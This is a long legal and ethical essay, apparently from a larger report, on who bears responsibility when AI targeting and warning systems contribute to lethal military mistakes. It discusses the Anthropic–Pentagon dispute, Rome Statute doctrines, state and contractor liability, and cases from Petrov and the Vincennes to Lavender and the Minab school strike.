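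On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, so the exclusion remained in force. That day, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

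For questions of moral responsibility, the appeals court was right that training is a form of control. A developer influences what its model tends to recommend in every later crisis, even after handing it over. But without access to the deployed model, the developer probably cannot tell whether a ministry is using it to summarise reports or to rank strikes. A developer is therefore easier to blame for concealing that its model often escalated in tests than for one mistaken recommendation.

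Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would clearly have applied to the border case, because the system only advised and a person approved the strike. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying on 20 November that the terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the terms might cover some advice about strikes, but the court reports describe only the two restrictions.

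A government that insists on the right to use a model for any lawful purpose takes on more responsibility for how it uses the model. It cannot easily complain afterwards that the supplier should have prevented a use the government demanded. A supplier that accepts such terms still bears some responsibility, because it knows what it has agreed to.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide when to use force. But a company that openly refuses to sell its model for a certain use leaves that decision to the government, which can buy from another company or build its own model. A model that refuses without warning during an operation is harder to defend, because commanders cannot plan for a limit they do not know about.

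## What the law can and cannot assign

Contracts between suppliers and ministries settle who may use a model and for what, but not who is accountable to the families of the 140 people killed in the border case. That depends on several bodies of law with very different tests. Guilt under international criminal law depends on what a person intended and knew, state responsibility mostly does not depend on intent or knowledge, and product liability depends on whether a product was defective. The prime minister would probably not be convicted, but her state would very likely owe reparations.

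### War crimes and the mental element

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lets the court try people for war crimes such as directing an attack against civilians. The statute would not cover most of the deaths in the border case. The strike began an armed conflict, and in an armed conflict soldiers and missile launchers are lawful targets, whether or not the war was necessary. If some of the technicians were civilians, prosecutors would have to show that the attackers aimed at them, or expected civilian deaths that were clearly excessive relative to the military advantage.

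The mental element of a crime is what a person must have intended and known to be guilty of it. This can be hard to apply to someone who acted on a probability. Suppose that during a war, software gives a 90% probability that a building is a barracks. A commander bombs it, and it turns out to be a hostel full of civilian workers.

Article 30 of the statute generally requires both intent and knowledge, and it defines knowledge as awareness that something is the case or that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events" (quoted in Scharf and Bazzy, *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, 2026). The commander knew there was a one in ten chance that the building held civilians, which is not the same as knowing that it did. Lawyers might call this recklessness, or dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. *Algorithms, Automation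 and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that Article 30 excludes both, and that the ICC confirmed this strict reading in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. The printed error rate makes it hard for a leader to plead ignorance in a moral argument, but it gives an ICC prosecutor little help.

A commander who approves 50 such strikes knows that at least one will almost certainly hit civilians by mistake. But prosecutors usually charge particular attacks, and she can say that each one was probably lawful. The wording of Article 30 does not settle whether a court could consider the combined risk of all 50.

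Her mistake about the building also protects her. Under Article 32, reprinted in the University of Nottingham's *Mistake of fact*, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element. A sincere belief that the hostel was a barracks does negate it, apparently even if the belief was careless. Nigeria's Criminal Code, on the same page, is stricter and requires a mistake to be both honest and reasonable.

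The legal scholar Marta Bo examined this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), which covers AI support for targeting decisions as well as semi-autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises her conclusion that even dolus eventualis, a lower form of intent that courts might accept, would often be too demanding, because working with such systems changes the cognitive environment in which people act. An officer who has seen the software be right 200 times may not think about the risk, so she cannot have accepted it, as dolus eventualis requires. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the same gap and expressly applies it to a human who relies on an algorithm.

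Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, thinks little of this is new. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller calls these non-criminal accidents and argues that a gap in responsibility for machines matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for people. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

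Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the comparison between human and machine error. Without good statistics on how often people misidentify targets, nobody can show that machines do better. Armed forces also mostly use AI together with people, and it is often impossible to separate the machine's error from the human's. She objects most to treating mistakes as inevitable. She quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe a planner who blames the commander for wanting a low casualty estimate and a commander who blames the planner's information. Each can believe he did nothing wrong, and if they used software, they can blame that too.

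Heller seems right about honest errors that nobody could have expected an officer to make, but Bo has the stronger argument about errors that an organisation could have predicted and did not correct. Her argument is mainly a reason to change the law, because a predictable error may still not satisfy Article 30. *“Mistakes” In War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) goes further and finds significant evidence that some such mistakes are already criminal. Courts have not tested this on AI, and Bo reports that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

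She also worries that the first prosecutions will make operators into moral crumple zones, a pattern she finds in some aviation accidents. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) treats over-reliance as the main legal concern with advisory systems. A court could easily mistake someone who passively approved a decision for the person who made it.

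### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of crimes she did not commit or order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, she is liable if forces under her effective control committed crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than intent.

Command responsibility under Article 28 does not fit cases involving AI, despite its appeal. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out that command responsibility depends on an underlying crime, and a machine that cannot form an intention may be unable to commit one. Alessandra Spadaro makes the point in the title of an article that Bo cites, "A Weapon is No Subordinate". A commander also cannot carry out the duty to punish when the subordinate is software.

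Command responsibility fits an AI system's advice even less well than it fits autonomous weapons. The system in the border case attacked nobody, and if the prime minister's order was a crime, she is liable for giving it. Command responsibility would matter if officers had knowingly labelled civilian buildings as barracks to please their general, and a superior had ignored the signs. Even then, the prime minister would be harder to convict than the general, because Article 28 generally requires that civilian superiors knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

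Bo expects prosecutors to focus more on people who merely fail to stop a bad strike, because people increasingly supervise targeting systems instead of choosing targets themselves. But according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can seemingly commit a crime by omission only if the law defines that crime by its result. The Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct, such as directing an attack against civilians, while the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require death or serious injury. A duty officer who let a strike on the hostel go ahead might therefore face charges under a national law based on the Protocol but not at the ICC.

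### The crime of aggression

The crime of aggression concerns the decision to start a war, so it fits the border case much better than war crimes law, which covers conduct within a war. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute covers planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression that is a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale.

Only someone in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression, and the same limit applies to accomplices. The prime minister qualifies, the chief of the defence staff probably does, and the head of intelligence might. The statistician who chose the base rate does not, even if her choice contributed more to the war than anyone else's.

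The prime minister's main defence would be that she believed an attack was coming. The ICC's official list of elements requires that the accused was aware of the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter, and she did not know that the launchers were on an exercise. But prosecutors could point out that she knew the attack might be up to a day away and that she could have telephoned the other government. If a state may strike first only when nothing else would work, those facts made the strike unlawful even if she was right about the attack.

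This argument is good but might not be enough for a conviction. Lawyers disagree about when a state may strike first, so a court might not regard one strike on a plausible warning as a manifest violation. The International Criminal Court may also lack jurisdiction. It cannot try the leaders of a state outside the Rome Statute for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a referral. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France have joined the court.

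### The state

The rules for states avoid most of these difficulties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in 2001. Article 2, which HSE's *Mistake of Fact in International Law* (2020) quotes, lists two conditions for a wrongful act: the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Neither condition includes guilt or intent, although a particular obligation may have its own mental element.

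Attribution here means only that the law treats an act as the state's. The conduct of any state organ counts, including the prime minister's, the army's and the intelligence agency's. The families would not have to find out who set the action threshold or why the estimate was 82%. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, because a commander authorises their use and must do so lawfully. It argues that the real difficulty in such cases comes from international law, which was already unclear about mistakes, rather than from AI.

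### An honest mistake about an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) notes that such a state must still show that its response was necessary and proportionate. The law is much less clear when the state honestly and reasonably expected an attack that was never coming. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) is a book about mistakes of this kind, and its publisher describes their implications as not yet fully mapped out.

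A passage in the legal journal JUSTICE would permit self-defence when there is "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, even if that conclusion is mistaken. Governments are never certain before an attack, so requiring certainty would abolish anticipatory self-defence. The law on conduct within a war also allows for error. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of cyber warfare that HSE quotes, accepts that an attack on civilians can be lawful if the attacker reasonably took them for a lawful target and did everything required to verify this.

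The opposite view is that only the facts count. *Self-defence and non-state actors* describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack "as a factual occurrence", though it concerns attacks by armed groups, not false alarms. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* cites the International Court of Justice's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment to support the view that mistaken force may be unlawful. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The court described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". It also expected the United States to prove that Iran was responsible, and found the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

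A state that relied on an opaque estimate would struggle to meet that burden. It could show the judges the 82% figure but not the reasons for it, and they might well consider the figure only suggestive.

CCDCOE also points to the International Law Commission's commentary on countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty, that a state takes in response to another state's wrong. Under that commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. It would be odd if a state bore the risk of error when it suspended a treaty but not when it fired missiles. The comparison is imperfect because a state can usually check its facts before suspending a treaty but may have only minutes before a missile arrives.

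The facts-only view has a better argument in its favour. If the mistaken strike was lawful self-defence, the neighbour had no right to fight back, since a state cannot lawfully use force against lawful force. It is very hard to justify a rule that would have required the neighbour's soldiers to accept being bombed because someone else's software was wrong.

A compromise would treat the strike as wrongful, so that the neighbour could defend itself, but go easier on a state that had been careful. Regojo Montero, a law student, proposes that a reasonable mistake should reduce the reparations a state owes, which in effect gives the careful state a partial excuse but no justification. Vidmar asks whether international law has room for excuses at all, since there is no court with compulsory jurisdiction to consider them case by case. The law review article on Flight PS752, an airliner that Iran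 shot down by mistake in 2020, rejects leniency and suggests strict liability, under which even a careful state is fully responsible.

In the original border case, the state would be liable on all these views. Its mistake was unreasonable, because its own foreign ministry had known about the exercise for four days. Even if the prime minister personally did not know, the state can hardly claim ignorance, since the ministry is one of its organs. The views differ on the harder case, where the estimate was 90%, the neighbour sent no notice and its leader refused to take the call. There the state might owe nothing, reduced reparations or full reparations, depending on which view is right.

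States have sometimes rejected claims of anticipatory self-defence. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*. The precedent has limited use here because Israel feared a weapon that Iraq might build later, not an attack within a day.

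Even clear liability may go unenforced. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally cannot try a foreign state for its military acts. The 140 families would probably depend on their government to negotiate a settlement with the country that bombed them.

### Companies

The families could sue the company that supplied the system under product liability law, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of negligence. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. But the families would still have to prove a defect, and one false warning at 82% would not be enough. They would have a better claim if the company had known that most alerts were false and left this out of the manual, or if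 the screen had presented a raw score as a probability. The company would reply that the government freely chose to strike.

American law gives military contractors further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court decided that state law could not hold a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

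- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court confirmed that this protection has limits. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at an American base in Afghanistan killed five people in a suicide bombing. The army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier severely injured in the attack, sued the company. A lower court blocked his claim because it arose from wartime combat activities, ruling that this applied even if Fluor had disobeyed the military's instructions. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

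Under these rulings, responsibility for a warning system would depend partly on who set its threshold. If the Pentagon specified that a strike should top the list above 80%, and the supplier complied and disclosed the false alarms it knew about, the supplier would have a strong defence. The defence would be much weaker if the 80% was the supplier's own default and was not mentioned in the contract. The court notes that *Boyle* would generally not protect the maker of a stock model, so an ordinary commercial language model might get little protection. Suppliers therefore have a reason to make governments choose the threshold in writing, which would also help an inquiry. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their risks and prices.

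The families of foreign soldiers would still face serious obstacles. Even without this protection, a company would be liable only if they proved their case under ordinary state law. The Supreme Court also left contractors protected where their conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own", and a decision to launch missiles is clearly the military's own. Both cases concerned American servicemen, so neither decided whether a foreign soldier's relatives could sue.

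The EU's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). The stated reasons are that national security belongs to the member states and that international law is the better framework for military AI. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements therefore apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to software used only to rank missile strikes. If a company also sells a military model to civilians, the Act still covers its civilian uses, which may indirectly improve the version that a ministry buys.

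### When a probability counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to the border case in a ruling about a bank loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in broad terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

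In December 2023 the court rejected that argument. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The court held that calculating the probability is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also feared that people would otherwise lack protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it only prepared the decision, while the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

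Like SCHUFA, the company in the border case would argue that its software only gave a probability. Many accounts of AI governance would support this argument. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), for example, insist in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are different. The court did not deny the difference, but it looked at how much the next person in the chain relied on the number. By that standard, if a prime minister approves whatever tops the list, the supplier's estimate would count as a decision, and the supplier would have to explain it.

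The ruling does not apply to war, because EU data protection law does not cover member states' national security activities. The law also protects individuals who are scored, while the 82% was about a state. The test would be hard to use anyway, since a prime minister may make only one such decision in her life, whereas the German court could look at what banks usually did with low scores. It would work better for targeting, where an armed force can count how many of the software's thousands of recommendations its officers approved. If they approved 99% of them in a few seconds each, it would be hard to argue that the software only advised.

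The prime minister should still be responsible if the idea is applied to war. The court applied the rules to the credit agency, but it did not declare that the bank had no responsibility of its own. Similarly, a leader can have a duty to question an estimate even when the supplier has a duty to explain it.

### Proposals to change criminal law

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to monitor a system, intervene when it went wrong, and make sure that its developers had trained and tested it properly. They would be liable if they should have known about its unlawful results. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each has a kind of authority over the system.

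The main objection is that judges are not allowed to stretch criminal law this way. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve doubts in favour of the accused. Treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate" is an analogy, and Article 28 still requires a crime by someone under the commander's control. Calling a programmer a commander is a further stretch, since she has no power to stop the strike and may have left the company a year before it.

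The second idea is accessory liability, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". It relies on the Katanga case, which Justice in Conflict cites to show how strict the law is. The two readings are compatible. The ICC convicted Katanga as an accessory because he knowingly made a significant contribution to a group that was committing crimes, although he had not carried them out himself. The court was flexible about how he took part but did not accept a mere risk in place of knowledge. The statute also refers to a group of persons with a common purpose. Software is not a person, and an army that follows a faulty recommendation in good faith has no criminal purpose for anyone to assist.

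Scharf and Bazzy make a good case against strict criminal liability, which would allow convictions without proof of any guilty state of mind. Supporters of that approach draw on the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted members of a joint criminal plan of further crimes committed by others, but only if those crimes were foreseeable. The tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply this doctrine, and the Rome Statute does not include it.

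A simpler reform would amend the law to make it a crime to recklessly cause civilian deaths. Bo expects the law to move in this direction and to give more weight to which risks a person could foresee and understand. The change would not require pretending that software is a soldier. It would cover a commander who bombed the hostel on a 60% estimate when she could have sent a drone to look, and perhaps an official who hid a system's error rate.

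Bo's own earlier work contains the most serious objection. Recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, and people who trust a machine may lose that awareness. The law would also give armed forces another reason to prefer screens that show no probabilities, since a commander who sees only "barracks" has not been warned that the label may be wrong. Lawmakers could address this by making it an offence to approve strikes without finding out the error rate, but that would be closer to negligence, and governments may be unwilling to let their own officers risk prison for carelessness. Neither version would cover the decision to start the war unless states also changed the law on aggression.

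### War torts

In *War Torts* (2022), Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes leaving the law on war crimes as it is and requiring states to compensate civilians for harm they cause in armed conflict, even when they acted lawfully. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. The proposal addresses what Crootof, quoted by Bo, calls the law of armed conflict's "built-in accountability gap". States owe reparations for wrongful acts but generally not for lawful mistakes. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021), on an American drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul, presents it as surprising that the law did not require compensation.

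War torts suit cases involving machine advice better than the proposals for criminal liability do. The hostel workers' relatives would have to show that the state's bomb killed the workers, but not what the commander knew or how the software reached its 90% estimate. The state could then recover some of the compensation from a supplier that had broken its contract, and could prove the breach far more easily than the relatives could.

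The usual objection is that a rich state would treat the payments as a cost of doing business. At a million dollars per death, the 140 deaths in the border case would cost about as much as one or two modern fighter aircraft, which might not be enough to make a frightened government wait. Paying could also reduce the pressure to find out who was at fault. Crootof answers the second concern by keeping war crimes alongside war torts, much as a driver who kills someone can be both prosecuted and sued for damages.

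Her proposal also covers only civilians, and most of the dead in the border case were soldiers. The soldiers' families would still have to show that the strike itself was unlawful. States could extend the scheme to everyone killed in a mistaken first strike, which seems fair because these soldiers were not at war when the missiles hit them. But the governments most likely to strike first would have to agree to it.

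## Who was held responsible in real cases

Courts have hardly ever applied these rules to someone who acted on a machine's output, so the evidence about who is held responsible for mistakes comes mostly from military inquiries, settlements and denials. Some of it is more than forty years old, because armed forces used computers to judge threats long before machine learning became common. The two cases closest to a decision to start a war are both Soviet.

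### The RYaN model

In 1981 the Soviet KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and it included a computer model. Most public knowledge of the model comes from a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. According to the board, the model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data to compare Soviet power with American power, which it set at 100. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe at 60, but by 1984 the model rated it at 45.

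The KGB model produced a score of relative strength, not a probability estimate. A score of 45 suggested danger only to someone who already believed the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead. The KGB had built the model around that belief, so no score could be evidence against it.

KGB headquarters also told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights burning late in ministries and rises in the price paid to blood donors, though Britain does not pay its donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not expect an attack. They reported what headquarters had asked for anyway, and their reports alarmed headquarters further.

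In November 1983, during a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The advisory board thought the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Some historians, including Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. Nobody has shown how much the model's scores influenced the leaders.

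There was no attack, and there is no public record of any Soviet inquiry into the model. It remains unclear who chose the weights or the safe level of 60, though those people would have had a large part in the decision if the Soviet Union had struck first because of a low score.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

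He told them it was a false alarm. He later said that he thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he had no confirmation from ground radar. He was an engineer who knew the system well, so he was competent to disagree with it, and some of his reasons came from outside it. No missiles arrived, and investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

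Petrov also said that he had put the chances of a real attack at about even. He therefore left considerable doubt out of the "false alarm" report he gave his superiors, much as the top rating the computer gave him left out the possibility of error. Most people think he was right to make that report, but if the attack had been real, an inquiry might have blamed him for reporting a false alarm as fact when he was so unsure.

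Petrov's superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. He left the army the following year. He believed that his superiors could not reward him without punishing the influential people who had built the system. That explanation is plausible but rests on his word. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, after his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, described it.

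Petrov decided what to report, not whether to launch, so his position was closer to that of a duty officer who confirms a warning than to a prime minister's. Popular accounts often say that he alone prevented a nuclear war, but in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have decided to launch, because the decision required confirmation from several systems.

### The USS Vincennes

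On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One crew member had picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner.

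Rogers had a few minutes to decide. The ships' radio warnings brought no answer, and he fired two missiles. They killed all 290 people on board.

The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could separate Aegis's output from the crew's errors because the system had recorded its data. The tapes showed a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian signal. The inquiry blamed the misreading on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack. It found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended better displays, because the existing ones did not easily show whether an aircraft was climbing. Fault is hard to assign in such a case because the crew misread a correct number that the designers had made easy to misread.

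Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer in the ship's control room, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, did not approve it. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the 248 Iranian dead to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The United States did not accept legal responsibility, and no one admitted culpability.

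Although good data existed, American officials did not give the public an honest account at first. They said the airliner had been descending and had left its normal route. Admiral William Crowe, who had been the country's most senior military officer, did not acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system twice misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March it classified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to respond. They fired, killing the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Between the two incidents, an American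 F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

The crews saw a label for each object, with no probability that it was correct. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Its designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

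The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to kill someone, and the people who approved largely automatic operation in such crowded skies could have predicted that.

A British inquiry found that the causes included how the system classified missiles, the rules for firing, the crew's training and the unit's poor communications. It also found that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. Several organisations controlled these things, so each could regard its own contribution as minor. Neither country published its full findings. Although the causes are fairly clear, there is no public record of punishment for anyone who fired, trained the crews or set the rules.

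### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is the most disputed case because its figures come from anonymous sources. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to rate nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

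According to these officers, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90% belonged to militants. It then let officers take targets from the list without independently examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. This check could reveal that the software had confused a woman with her husband, but not that it had mistaken a male police officer or aid worker for a fighter.

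If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. That figure is very uncertain because nobody outside the army knows how officers chose the sample or whom they counted as a militant. Abraham's sources also said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold. If the army lowered it to get more targets, the added names would probably have been wrong more often than those in the original sample.

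The officers said that the army often bombed the marked men at home and, in the early weeks, permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People had to choose that allowance, and it would have made the strikes deadly to civilians even if every name on the list had been correct.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of how they worked. Their account is detailed, and several of them agreed on the main points, but the army has not released the logs, the sample or the list of targets that would settle the matter.

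There is no public record of Israel investigating anyone for approving a wrong name from Lavender. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The published allegations centred on starvation and other treatment of civilians, and did not depend on the software.

### Maven and the school in Minab

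The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to find and coordinate targets. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, Maven ran Claude, the model at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account of what went wrong at Minab. It relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, who said that Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks calculates that this left about 86 seconds per targeting decision, but that figure is only the average interval between strikes. Because several teams could work at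 once and staff had prepared some targets earlier, it is weaker evidence about review than the Lavender officer's 20 seconds.

One of the sites staff entered into Maven was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The military's main intelligence database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility because it stood on land that had been part of their compound. According to the officials, the school was one of the targets recommended for the first day. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

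The information that could have saved them was available. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Military Times reports that the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. As with the unread exercise notice in the border case, someone in the government had the information, but it did not reach the people who approved the strike.

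The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said users often form their own understanding of what such tools do. If both accounts are right, the staff expected the software to check the data, which the company considered the staff's job.

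Palantir has since added a function that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, and one person familiar with it said it had already found some. This suggests an earlier check was technically possible, but not that the company had promised one.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It also cites a statement by Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, that AI helped to process information while humans kept the final authority over targets. The claims about Minab have very different support:

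| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Strong: a preliminary US inquiry and United Nations investigators both reached this conclusion, though the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| American forces used AI to process information for targeting in this war | Established: Cooper said so |
| The school passed through Maven and became a recommended target | Credible but unpublished: officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg |
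| Staff relied too much on Maven to catch old intelligence | Alleged by the same officials, while Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| An AI model mistook the school for a base by itself | No published evidence |

The original error seems to have been an old database entry, which would have misled a human planner too. AI may have made the error worse by speeding up the work and giving people the impression that the entry had been checked.

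### Who has answered for Minab

According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had quickly, though not publicly, found American forces likely responsible. The Pentagon then began a fuller investigation, which the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said had been almost complete for several months before September. In July, President Trump said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

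United Nations investigators published the strongest official findings on 17 September. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby base. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

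The investigators thought the failure went beyond negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that they believed the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and was reckless about it. They also said it had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Bloomberg's account emphasizes the old classification and the staff's trust in Maven. Both accounts could be true, but if an officer believed the software would have flagged an outdated entry, it is harder to show that the officer personally knew of the risk, and the International Criminal Court generally requires more than recklessness. The United States had the 2019 warning, even if no individual who approved the strike did.

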